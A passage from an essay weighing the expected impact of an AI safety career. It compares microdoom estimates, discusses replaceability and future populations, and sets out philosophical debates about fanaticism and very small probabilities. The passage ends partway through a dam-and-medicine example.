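Percentage points can also be misleading when the danger recurs every year. Howes considers permanently halving a yearly risk of extinction. If the risk is *p* per year, humanity can expect to last 1/*p* years, so halving the risk adds another 1/*p* years. Cutting the yearly risk from 50% to 25% therefore adds two years, while cutting it from 1% to 0.5% adds a hundred, even though the first cut is fifty times larger in percentage points.

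### Small changes to lasting values

Preventing a catastrophe is not the only way to improve the long-term future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids one, with 1 standing for what happens if you do nothing and 2 for what happens if you act. Counting a catastrophe as zero, the change in expected value is:

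*(P₂ − P₁) × K₁ + P₂ × (K₂ − K₁)*

The first part comes from making survival more likely, and the second from making the surviving future better. In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction, which a strong world government would remove. But the government would be more authoritarian and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If a future in which humanity survives without this government is worth 100, the gain from safer survival is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the loss from a worse future is 1 × 5 = 5. Someone who looked only at the risk of extinction would choose the government and leave the world 4 points worse off.

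By the same formula, if the chance of survival is 90%, the career with a 10 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe is worth as much as one that improves the surviving future by 11 parts in a million. That improvement may well be easier to achieve, because your work has to be decisive to prevent an extinction but may only have to add to everybody else's to shift the values that shape the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a possible future in which groups with different values divide up the resources of space. Slightly increasing the influence of the better values beforehand could slightly increase the share of those resources that people put to good use.

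Efforts to change values can also have a small chance of a large effect, because many changes to values depend on whether a law or treaty contains a particular clause. A campaigner for the rights of conscious AI systems may be in this position. And it isn't obvious whose values are better. In the discussion that Tremlett introduced, Tyler John, a researcher and philanthropic adviser, offered what he called a cynical view, that efforts to change values are long-term power grabs by people with certain values.

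A more basic objection is that small changes in values fade over time, while extinction is permanent. The research organisation Forethought replies in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the past is a poor guide here, because the things that have kept societies changing may stop. Rulers die and their successors think differently, but an AI system that enforces a constitution would not age, and its owners could compare it with stored copies to check that its goals had not changed. Star systems may be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them. Even a brief hold on power could become lasting if a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20 years, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40.

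William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote the essay, expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. He thinks most of that reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI taking over. This is a personal judgement, and other philosophers disagree. In the discussion, MacAskill called it "quite a bit more likely" that values or institutions become permanent this century than that extinction occurs, while Andreas Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. Both were comparing permanent values or institutions only with extinction, which the debate defined as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation might not count.

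A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarises the case for looking beyond existential risk, objected, suggesting that most of the permanent changes people could predictably influence would leave the future less than 10% as good as it might have been. If so, these changes would themselves be existential catastrophes, and preventing them would be largely an all-or-nothing matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* responds to arguments of this kind by saying that if several groups divide the future between them, its value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

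Someone choosing between the two kinds of work can factor in the doubt about permanence. If a change in values has only a one in ten chance of lasting, and is worth next to nothing otherwise, it must improve the future by 110 parts in a million to match the career that averts a catastrophe in 10 cases in a million. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in the same discussion that if extinction is both near and likely, work on values won't have time to take effect.

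## Estimates of how much one person can change

The running example was a career with an assumed 10 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe. A few people have tried to estimate the real figure, usually in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so the career in the example averts ten. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average.

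Estimates for an ordinary newcomer range from about 0.01 to 50 microdooms. People calculated these figures from inputs they chose, and none was measured, so the inputs deserve more attention than the results.

### Three models from 2023

Three informal models from 2023 start from a field of 350 people and an existential risk from AI above 20%. One of them assumes diminishing returns. A workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people, which means that every doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk. The 351st person then contributes:

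*20% × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.00496%, or just under 50 microdooms*

The field has grown since. AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, according to one count. With that number in the formula, the next person averts about 16 microdooms. The count missed people who do safety work elsewhere, such as in universities. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimated that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. With 3,000 people in the formula, the next person averts about 6 microdooms.

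Raising the ideal size of the workforce from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the original estimate only from 50 microdooms to 35. The curve also implies, less plausibly, that the first 350 people had already cut the risk by about 10 percentage points by 2023, and that the second person ever to join cut it by 1.2 points, or 12,000 microdooms. Anyone who doubts that AI safety had achieved so much by then should also doubt the estimate of 50 microdooms, because both come from the same formula.

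Another of the 2023 models assumes that the 350 people were reducing the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them accounted for nine tenths of the effect. A typical professional, between the 10th and 90th percentiles, then averts 10 to 270 microdooms. The upper figure is generous, since a Pareto curve with this much skew would put the 90th percentile at about 118. The median is 31, but the mean is 286, because a few people do so much. The mean is the right figure to use if you have no idea where you would fall, but once you have good evidence that you are typical, your expected effect is about a tenth of that.

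The last model is linear, so each newcomer lowers the risk by the same amount. If growing from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, each newcomer averts about 10 microdooms. If the same reduction took 100,000 people, each would avert about one.

### Two estimates from 2026

A rough estimate from April 2026 has a middle case and a low case. In the middle case, the field has a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5 percentage points, and 2,500 researchers share the credit, which comes to 10 microdooms each. In the low case, the field has a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1 percentage point, and 10,000 researchers share the credit, which comes to 0.01 microdooms each. Even the low case amounts to saving about one life per year of work. The middle case treats a 5% reduction as 5 percentage points. If the field instead removed 5% of a 10% risk, the result would be one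 microdoom each.

In the same month, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, with a calculator meant to convince sceptics. It compares a new graduate's research with donations to charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends for saving lives cheaply. These are its main inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
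| Share of that risk removed by each doubling of research | 5% |
| Research the newcomer adds | 1.7 researcher-years, in a field total of about 15,000 |
| Part of it that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 |

The newcomer adds so little research because the career lasts only 3.6 years, from graduation in 2029 until AI makes the work either unnecessary or too late, and because junior researchers produce less than senior ones. Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling, so the newcomer's effect is:

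*0.75% × 5% × 0.00016 × 30% = 0.018 in a million, or 0.018 microdooms*

With 90 billion people at stake, that saves about 1,650 lives. Saving that many through donations would cost $6.6 million. The published total is $13.6 million, about twice as much, and the stated inputs do not explain the difference. The headline figure of $5.1 million a year is based on the larger total, and would be about $2.5 million if based on $6.6 million. In one variation, lowering the 5% to 3% should reduce the result by two fifths, to about $3.1 million a year, but the student reports $1 million.

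The student had attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but in May a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student couldn't say where 0.75% had come from and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* now carries a note that its author endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. If the risk were 25%, the newcomer would avert 0.61 microdooms.

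### Where a factor of a thousand comes from

The logarithmic model from 2023 and the student's calculator use the same kind of curve. But with 1,100 people in the field, the 2023 model gives 16 microdooms, about 860 times the calculator's 0.018. Differences in four inputs explain the gap, if the baseline risk in the 2023 model is exactly 20%.

| Input | 2023 model | 2026 calculator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
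| Baseline risk | 20% | 0.75% | 27 |
| Share of the risk removed by each doubling | 6% | 5% | 1.2 |
| What the newcomer adds to the total | 1 in 1,100 | 1.7 in 15,000 | 8 |
| Part that nobody else would have done | 100% | 30% | 3.3 |

The two tractability estimates in the second row agree closely, but this is very weak evidence that they are right, because both rest on guesses. The student took the 5% from a forum comment that had suggested 5 to 10%, and says that nobody has measured it. The 6% is derived from the assumption that 100,000 people could eliminate a 20% risk. Other guesses differ far more. The whole field reduces the risk by an expected 2.5 percentage points in the middle case from April 2026 and by 0.01 points in the low case, a factor of 250. The larger number of researchers accounts for the other factor of four.

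Tractability is hard to measure because nobody can count the catastrophes that safety research has averted. The number of AI safety papers at major machine-learning conferences grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, but this measures effort, not reduced risk. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings. The paper count doesn't show whether each doubling removed 5% of the risk or 0.05%, and the models require that figure as an input.

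80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* responds to people who doubt the risks can be reduced by arguing that, given the stakes, letting them play out makes sense only if you think they are extremely hard to reduce. Someone choosing between this work and another good option still needs to know whether "extremely hard" means one person can lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 10 microdooms (10 in a million) or by 0.01 microdooms.

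For someone torn between those two figures, the higher one dominates the average, as the hopeful model did for the pessimist: even a 10% chance of 10 microdooms adds 1 microdoom to the average. Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that when an estimate rests on guesses, a very high result is often a sign of error, so people should adjust it towards what they would have expected beforehand. Karnofsky thought most adjustments were much too small, having found that closer study of a charity usually uncovered unwarranted optimism. Those charities could at least check their results, which someone trying to prevent a single future catastrophe can't do. So the 10% chance should be lower if the only support for the high estimate is that somebody published it.

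### The next person to join

Some of these models calculate an average by dividing the field's whole effect by the number of people in it. A person deciding whether to join needs the marginal effect, which is how much the field's effect would change if they joined. On the logarithmic curve with 3,000 people, the average person averts 46 microdooms, but the next person to join averts only 6. The skewed model and the April estimate both use averages, so they probably overstate a newcomer's effect.

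Returns don't have to diminish, however. A team may need to reach a certain size before it can make progress on a problem, and on the logistic curve described earlier, the marginal effect rises before it falls. Past projects offer little guidance on how large that team must be. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and the Apollo programme employed some 400,000 people, while Isaac Newton worked out the law of gravitation more or less alone.

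The marginal effect also depends on replaceability, which is how much of your work somebody else would have done if you hadn't taken the job. Suppose you would avert 10 microdooms in a job and the runner-up would avert 8. If the runner-up leaves the field when you are hired, you have added 2. If the runner-up instead takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, you have added all 10.

The calculator's 30% is a judgement about how replaceable newcomers are. In the post, the student argues that they are not fully replaceable because applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. But if applicants are multiplying faster than jobs, more people are waiting to take any given job, so the figures could just as well support the opposite conclusion. The figures support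 the student's reading only if most of the applicants couldn't do the work.

How easily someone can be replaced varies a great deal with the job. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and organisers expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026, so someone else could often do a junior researcher's job almost as well. Organisations have more trouble finding experienced heads of operations and senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and they hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A competent manager who has never considered the field may therefore contribute more than a talented graduate who has planned for years to enter it.

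AI systems that do safety research can also shrink one person's share of the total. Suppose they do ten times as much of it as people do before the dangerous period arrives. The total in the calculator rises from 15,000 researcher-years to 165,000, and the newcomer's 1.7 years avert 0.0017 microdooms instead of 0.018. But if the newcomer uses AI to produce eleven times as much, their share and their effect stay the same. A person's effect then depends largely on whether they have access to the best systems and enough computing power to run them. Deciding what AI systems should research and checking whether their results can be trusted may be the human work that stays valuable longest, which is another reason senior people are in demand.

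### How many lives are at stake

Microdooms measure a change in probability. Turning them into lives requires a view about how many people a catastrophe would prevent from living. In 2013, Nick Bostrom imagined what he called a conservative case, in which humanity survives on Earth for a billion years with a stable population of one billion. That makes a little over 10 quadrillion lives (10^16). Reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point", or one in 100 million, would then be worth:

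*10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8, or 100 million lives*

Bostrom's tiny reduction in existential risk is 0.01 microdooms, the same as the low case from April 2026. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, this reduction saves an expected 80 lives.

The philosopher Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this makes an enormous achievement look small. Humanity would have to get through ten million centuries to live out Bostrom's billion years. If the risk in each century is *r*, the total risk over *N* centuries is:

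*total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N*

If existential risk is 10% per century, which many people worried about it would consider low for this century, humanity has practically no chance of surviving a billion years. To raise that chance to even one in 100 million, someone would have to cut the risk in every century to about two in a million, roughly 50,000 times lower.

A person working on AI today can hope to affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few. Preventing a catastrophe now saves the future only until a later catastrophe happens. If every later century has the same risk *r*, that is again 1/*r* centuries on average, counting this one. The table shows what Bostrom's reduction is worth if it applies only to this century and each century has a billion lives.

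| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Lives saved by the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| None for a billion years | 10 million | 100 million |

A constant 10% risk makes the reduction a million times less valuable. Thorstad adds that the population might fall far below a billion, which would shrink the figures further.

One reader replied that the risk may not be constant. Humanity could be passing through a dangerous period, after which settling other planets or some lasting political stability would make it much safer. The reader's model assumes a 10% risk in each of the next ten centuries, then a risk of one in a million per century. Under this model, Bostrom's reduction would save about 3.9 million lives. The reader gives the model a credence of at least 5%, and even at 5% the expected number of lives saved is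 about 190,000. A fairly small chance of lasting safety therefore restores much of the value that Thorstad's objection removed. It is very hard to say whether 5% is too generous, since no species has ever made itself that safe.

Two people who agree about how much a project reduces the risk from AI can still report different numbers of microdooms if one counts only the risk this century and the other counts the total risk over all time. Under the second definition, preventing a catastrophe this century counts only if nothing else destroys humanity later. If nine more centuries follow with a 10% risk each, work that averts 10 microdooms this century reduces the total by only about 4.

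The student's calculator already reduces its count of future people to allow for later dangers. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% risk in each, it gives 165 billion future people. Halving that, because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, and adding the people now alive gives about 90 billion. This is eleven times the present population but far fewer than Bostrom's quadrillions.

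### Counting only people alive today

Many people doubt that they should count future generations, or that anyone can predict how many there will be. Leaving future generations out reduces the calculator's 1,650 lives to about 150. Matching that by donating would take roughly $220,000 a year for 3.6 years, after the calculator's allowance for the chance that AI makes some of the donations pointless. A few well-paid people can give that much, but hardly anyone could match the published $5.1 million.

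The next table changes the baseline risk and keeps the calculator's other inputs the same. The lowest figure comes from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, who took part in a tournament on existential risk whose results were published in 2023. The 1% figure is roughly the chance of an AI takeover that 80,000 Hours attributes to Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two critics of the case for worrying.

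| Forecast | Baseline risk | Microdooms averted | Lives saved, of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 0.38% | 0.009 | 75 |
| Belrose and Pope | 1% | 0.025 | 200 |
| Expert median, slow AI progress, 2026 | 2% | 0.05 | 390 |
| Expert median, rapid AI progress, 2026 | 10% | 0.25 | 2,000 |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | 0.61 | 4,900 |

These forecasts are not all about the same event. The 2026 medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which set its threshold for a catastrophe at the death of a tenth of humanity. If the catastrophe killed only slightly more than that, the figures in those rows would be about 39 and 200.

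The career in global health saved 200 lives, but it presumably lasted about 40 years. At the same pace it would save 18 lives in 3.6 years, fewer than any row of the table. So the case for working on AI safety holds without vast numbers of future people or a high estimate of the risk, but it depends on how tractable the problem is. If each doubling of research removes 1% of the risk instead of 5%, the superforecasters' row falls to 15 lives, slightly fewer than the 18 for global health. All these figures leave out the chance that the work does harm.

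The comparison is closer for a small donor. Suppose employing the calculator's newcomer costs $100,000 a year and a donor gives $5,000 towards it. With a 1% risk, the donation saves 2.7 lives on average, compared with 1.25 if it goes to a charity that saves a life for $4,000. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it saves about one. But the 30% was a guess about how replaceable a new employee is, and money may be easier or harder to replace than people. If a large foundation would have paid the salary anyway, the donor has mostly saved the foundation $5,000, and the effect depends on what the foundation does with that money.

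## Whether very small chances of success should count

Published estimates put an ordinary newcomer's chance of averting an AI catastrophe between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 20,000. Some people feel that a chance this small shouldn't count at all, however much is at stake.

Pascal's mugging, the kind of deal offered in the coin story, is the best-known puzzle behind that feeling. Eliezer Yudkowsky first posed it as an unsolved problem, not as advice, according to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, a forum reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews. In a simple version, a stranger asks for the $100 in your wallet and promises to bring you something far more valuable tomorrow. You think the chance that the stranger is honest is one in a trillion, so the stranger promises a reward worth $200 trillion, which gives the deal an expected value of $200. If you become more doubtful, the stranger names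 a larger reward. You can object that larger promises are harder to believe, but this stops the expected value from growing only if your belief shrinks at least as fast as the promises grow.

Fanaticism, in decision theory, is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. More exactly:

*for any probability ε above zero and any sure good v, there is a good V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain*

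Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how much value there can be must prefer some gambles with a tiny chance of success to a guaranteed good. However small the chance ε of gaining value V, the gamble has a higher expected value than a guaranteed value v if V exceeds v/ε. Many philosophers take this as a reason to distrust expected value.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) defends the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a certain but modest one. It argues that this view is less absurd than what you have to accept to avoid it. The paper opens with a donor who has $2,000. One charity will spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to run computers on positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future, and has a minute chance of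 making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson intuitively favours the bednets but doesn't trust that intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

One argument, which Wilkinson credits to Nicholas Beckstead, uses a chain of small trade-offs. The first option saves one life for certain. Each later option reduces the chance of success by a millionth of its previous value in exchange for a vastly larger prize.

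| Trades made | Chance of success | Lives saved if you succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 1 |
| 1 | 99.9999% | 10 billion |
| 2 | 99.9998% | Vastly more |
| 11.5 million | 1 in 100,000 | Vastly more again |
| 20.7 million | 1 in a billion | Vastly more again |

If every trade is an improvement, the gamble in the last row is better than saving one life for certain. The argument assumes that a large enough prize can always make up for some slight cut in the chance of winning it. It also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. People who think that some chances are too small to matter, or that value has a ceiling, reject the first assumption. Wilkinson admits that rejecting it may seem to have only a small drawback.

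The idea that larger benefits eventually stop making up for smaller chances is harder to accept once you ask where the cutoff is. Suppose it is a chance of one in a million. Then a one in a million chance of saving everybody alive would be no better than a very slightly higher chance of curing one headache. You can avoid this by letting the cutoff depend on how much is at stake. But then multiplying every possible result by the same number can change which option you prefer, which is odd if every life counts equally.

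Wilkinson's other arguments concern events that your choice can't affect. Philosophers first used this kind of objection against the view that we should maximise average happiness. That view implies that a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson's version relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anyone denies. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels.

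Suppose you care about the total value of everything that ever happens, but are uncertain what that total is, partly because you don't know things like how good life was in ancient Egypt. For a given level of total value, suppose there is a 40% chance that the world will fall short of it without your help, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will fall short by one life or less. Saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching that level by 1 in 10,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a vast number of lives raises it by 0.001 × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. If your uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot does better at every level. It is then the better option by stochastic dominance, which doesn't require calculating an expected value.

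This is awkward for opponents of fanaticism, because whether they should buy bednets today would depend on how much they know about Egyptian history. If they knew exactly how well the Egyptians lived, they would judge the long shot no better than saving one life for certain, but if they were unsure enough, they would have to judge it better. Wilkinson allows that people may know too much about Egypt for this to happen in practice, though they know far less about the rest of the universe.

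The Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists understand less well than Egypt, raises a further problem. Suppose you could dig there for years until you knew exactly how much value it had contained. Whatever you found, you would then judge the long shot no better than the sure life. Yet before you dig, you have to judge it better, and so act against a conclusion you already know you would reach. This argument also assumes that adding the same known amount of value to both options never changes which is better. People who put a ceiling on value reject that premise, but then their choice can depend on the actual facts about the ancient world as well as on their ignorance of those facts.

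### The objection from Russell and Goodsell

The claim that unaffected events shouldn't matter needs careful wording. The philosopher Jeffrey Russell, drawing on work by Zachary Goodsell and others, objected that its broadest form is incompatible with the combination of fanaticism and stochastic dominance. Consider a game that yields 2 units of value with a chance of 1/2, 4 with a chance of 1/4, 8 with a chance of 1/8, and so on forever. You play only if you call a coin toss correctly, so betting on heads is exactly as good as betting on tails. Then add a remote event that yields whatever the game yields, but only if the same coin lands heads. The table shows the combined value.

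| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You bet on heads | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| You bet on tails | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Betting on tails is now clearly better, so an event that you can't affect has broken the tie.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies by limiting the claim to remote events that are statistically independent of the options. This excludes the coin example, where one toss settles both your bet and the remote event, but it still covers what happened on the Nile, which has no connection to a coin you toss today. The argument for fanaticism still works with this narrower claim. Wilkinson defends the claim by pointing out that whatever the remote events were worth, you would face the same two options with the same amount added to each. If you would prefer one option whatever that amount was, you should prefer it without knowing the amount.

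But Wilkinson also shows that the narrower claim and stochastic dominance together imply almost everything that expected value theory implies, which leaves hardly any room for caution about risk. Anyone who would rather save 100 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 201 has to give up one of the two principles. If that caution seems reasonable to you, the argument may be a stronger reason to doubt the claim about remote events than to accept fanaticism.

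### Ignoring chances below a cutoff

Bradley Monton, another philosopher, would ignore sufficiently small probabilities, an idea that goes back at least to a letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. Monton argues that you only live once, so although expected value predicts your average result over many gambles, you won't live long enough to take a one in a billion gamble enough times to expect a win. Wilkinson replies that this suits private decisions better than moral ones, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that over a long enough series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value every time. Neither reply fits AI perfectly. If thousands of people work to prevent the same catastrophe, their gambles don't average out, because they all depend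 on whether that one catastrophe happens.

A more practical problem is that people can get around a cutoff by dividing one chance into several smaller ones. Suppose you ignore any chance of 1 in 1,000 or less, and a chemical plant has a 1 in 200 chance of a deadly leak this year. You would take that risk seriously. But if the leak is equally likely to come from any of ten valves, the owner can present you with ten separate risks of 1 in 2,000, and you will ignore them all.

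If you ignore very small chances, your choices can also depend on whether offers are pooled. This example is adapted from a proof in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023). You are about to spin a wheel with 1,000 equally likely slots, each worth $1,000. A dealer offers to add one cent to every slot if you give up $1,000 from slot 1. You ignore the 1 in 1,000 chance of landing there, so you accept. You then accept the same offer for slot 2, and so on around the wheel. After 1,000 deals every slot is worth $10, and you have lost $990 for certain. If the dealer had pooled the deals into one offer, you would have refused it.

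Somebody who ignores chances of one in a million or less would refuse to fund any of 1,000 AI safety researchers who each have a 1 in 10 million chance of averting a catastrophe. But they would fund an institute that employed all 1,000, because its chance is 1 in 10,000 if their contributions add up.

Tarsney considers a better kind of cutoff, which ignores only the very best and very worst results of each option, up to a total probability of perhaps 0.01%. Splitting a risk into smaller ones no longer hides it, because the pieces still count together. But this cutoff gives no reason to dismiss AI safety. Suppose your work lowers the risk from 10% to 9.999%. If you leave out the worst 0.01% of cases, the risk falls from 9.99% to 9.989%, which is the same improvement. You may still dislike being almost certain to have no personal effect, but that is different from ignoring small chances.

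### Capping value and counting background uncertainty

Another way to stop the mugger is to put a ceiling on value. If nothing can count for more than a trillion lives, a one in a billion chance of anything is worth at most 1,000 lives, and the mugger can't raise that limit by naming bigger numbers. The usual proposal is more gradual, with each extra life adding a little less value than the one before. But then the importance of saving a life depends on how many good lives there are elsewhere, so rescuing a million people would hardly count if the universe were already full of happy civilisations.

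A ceiling on value doesn't reliably favour the safe option either. Tarsney describes someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and have a very good future. Value in that future would be close to its ceiling, so saving one more life would add almost nothing, while extinction would lose nearly everything. This person may prefer even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain.

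*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes that rationality requires only that you avoid stochastically dominated options, once you have accounted for your uncertainty about the value of everything else in the universe. For ordinary gambles, this gives nearly the same result as expected value. Tarsney imagines a person who is 95% sure that the net value of everything else is between minus 500 and plus 500 lives, and who can take a gamble with a 50% chance of killing someone and a smaller chance of saving two people. Expected value favours the gamble once the chance of saving them passes 25%, and stochastic dominance once it passes about 25.2%. If the gamble could save 2,000 people instead, expected value favours it above 0.025%, but stochastic dominance favours it only above about 0.3%, a threshold twelve times as high.

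The more uncertain you are about how much value the rest of the universe contains, the smaller the chances you have to take seriously. Tarsney thinks this uncertainty should span at least a billion lives' worth of value. If so, you have to prefer a vast prize to saving one life for certain whenever the chance of the prize is well above one in a billion. If the chance is well below that, you may choose either. The threshold rises with the value of what you give up, so if the alternative is a career that certainly saves 200 lives, the threshold is roughly 200 in a billion, or 0.2 in a million.

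The drawback is that this theory often gives no answer. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022), a blog post, calls it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates the other, and treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values break down. The complaint is fair for everyday choices, but it seems less serious for extremely small chances, where it is plausible that either choice is permissible. Tarsney's later paper reaches a similar position. It shows that a strict ban on fanatical choices leads to losses like the one on the wheel, and suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should regard such gambles as optional.

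If you can't decide between these theories, you might give each some weight. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that fanaticism then outweighs the other theories, even if you think there is only a 1 in 10 billion chance that it is true, because the stakes are unlimited if it is. Michael O'Connor objects in the comments that rival theories don't share a single scale on which value can be counted. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument doesn't need a common unit, only judgements that one outcome is better under one theory than another outcome is under a different theory. But those judgements also compare value across theories, which O'Connor doubts anyone can do. The argument also has the same form as the mugging, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who would refuse the mugger.

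### How AI work compares with elections and engineering

Most of this dispute is about chances far smaller than those people in AI safety claim to have. In the next table, the figures for the Space Shuttle and aviation come from *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), an essay on risk management. The figure for campaign volunteers comes from Rob Wiblin, quoted in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*.

| Event | Chance |
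|---|---|
| Losing a shuttle on a launch, according to NASA engineers | 1 in 100 |
| AI safety newcomer averts a catastrophe, highest estimate | 1 in 20,000 |
| Losing a shuttle on a launch, NASA managers' target | 1 in 100,000 |
| Volunteer swings a US presidential election | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| Serious accident on a commercial flight | About 1 in 10 million |
| AI safety newcomer averts a catastrophe, lowest estimate | 1 in 100 million |
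| Success in one of Wilkinson's fanatical gambles | 1 in 10^100 |

The range for AI safety extends both above and below the range for volunteers. Wiblin notes that people may doubt whether the candidates differ enough to justify volunteering, but he has never heard anyone reject it just because it offers a low probability of a high payoff. Tarsney adds that both cases involve a small change to a middling probability. A candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning, and humanity has a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, whether or not you help.

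The comparison with engineering is less close, because the figures for shuttles and flights are chances of disaster, not chances of preventing one. Engineers can also rely on repetition, which AI safety doesn't offer. On Price's rough figures, halving the accident rate in commercial aviation would prevent one or two serious accidents a year, even though the chance of making a difference on any particular flight would be only about 1 in 20 million.

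The comparison with elections has a weakness too. A volunteer's chance can be estimated from data, such as past vote totals and the number of people campaigning, while the figures for AI are guesswork. Matthews argued that supporters of AI safety would have to know whether their chance of success was more like 10^-15 or 10^-50, and that nobody could be so precise. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replies that this confuses deep uncertainty with deep scepticism. If success depends on five independent things going right, and each has a one in ten chance, the overall chance is 1 in 100,000. The chance would fall to 10^-15 only if fifteen such things had to go right.

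One commenter defended Matthews by saying that if you can't tell from the evidence which tiny probability is right, you should spread your belief across all of them. If you give equal weight to every power of ten from 10^-5 down to 10^-50, the average is about 1 in 4 million, which is within the range for volunteers. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is equivalent to saving about 1,900 lives. As with the estimates in microdooms, nearly all of that comes from the top of the range. If the highest chance you find believable is 10^-8, the average falls to about 1 in 4 billion, equivalent to saving two lives. The result therefore depends on whether you have good reason to take a chance as high as 1 in 100,000 seriously.

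In reply to the charge of guesswork, Price says that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. Before the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, nobody had run large statistical trials of the seals that failed, but engineers had warned about them. Price adds that when you can't avoid a choice, doing nothing is just one of the options. This reply is a better defence of estimating the danger than of estimating one person's effect on it. The *Challenger* engineers understood the seals and knew that delaying the launch would prevent the explosion, whereas a newcomer to AI safety seldom knows of any step that would prevent a catastrophe.

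### Which conclusions depend on fanaticism

We can see where fanaticism makes a difference by calculating how many lives would have to be at stake for a career in AI safety to match a global health career that saves 200. As before, this calculation leaves out any chance that the work does harm.

| Chance of averting a catastrophe | Lives that must be at stake |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 4 million |
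| 1 in 100,000 | 20 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 20 billion |
| 1 in 10^15 | 200 million billion |

In the first three rows, the argument requires fewer lives than there are people alive today, so nobody needs fanaticism to prefer AI safety. At 1 in 100 million, it requires 20 billion lives, so it works only if we count some people who haven't been born yet. Counting them is a judgment about who matters, and a person can make it while still ignoring every chance below one in a billion.

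The last row is different because the chance is so small that only an astronomical number of lives can make up for it. Bostrom went further. Using an estimate of 10^52 possible future lives, he argued that reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth more than billions of lives. If you reject fanaticism, you can reject that argument and still accept the ones that rely on the first four rows. A cutoff high enough to exclude those as well, such as 1 in 10,000, would also imply that volunteering for a political campaign isn't worthwhile.

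## When your own effort will probably make no difference

Even on the highest published estimate, an ordinary newcomer to AI safety has a 99.995% chance of averting nothing. You can accept that small chances count and still hate those odds. This reluctance to gamble on how much good you yourself do is called difference-making risk aversion. It can favour the opposite choice from a wish to protect the world from bad outcomes, though the two are easily confused.

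Suppose a town has an old dam with a 10% chance of bursting this year, which would kill 1,000 people. A disease will also kill ten people unless they get medicine. You can buy the medicine, or you can buy warning sirens that would save 100 people if the dam burst. Either way, you save ten lives on average.

| | Dam holds (90%) | Dam bursts (10%) |
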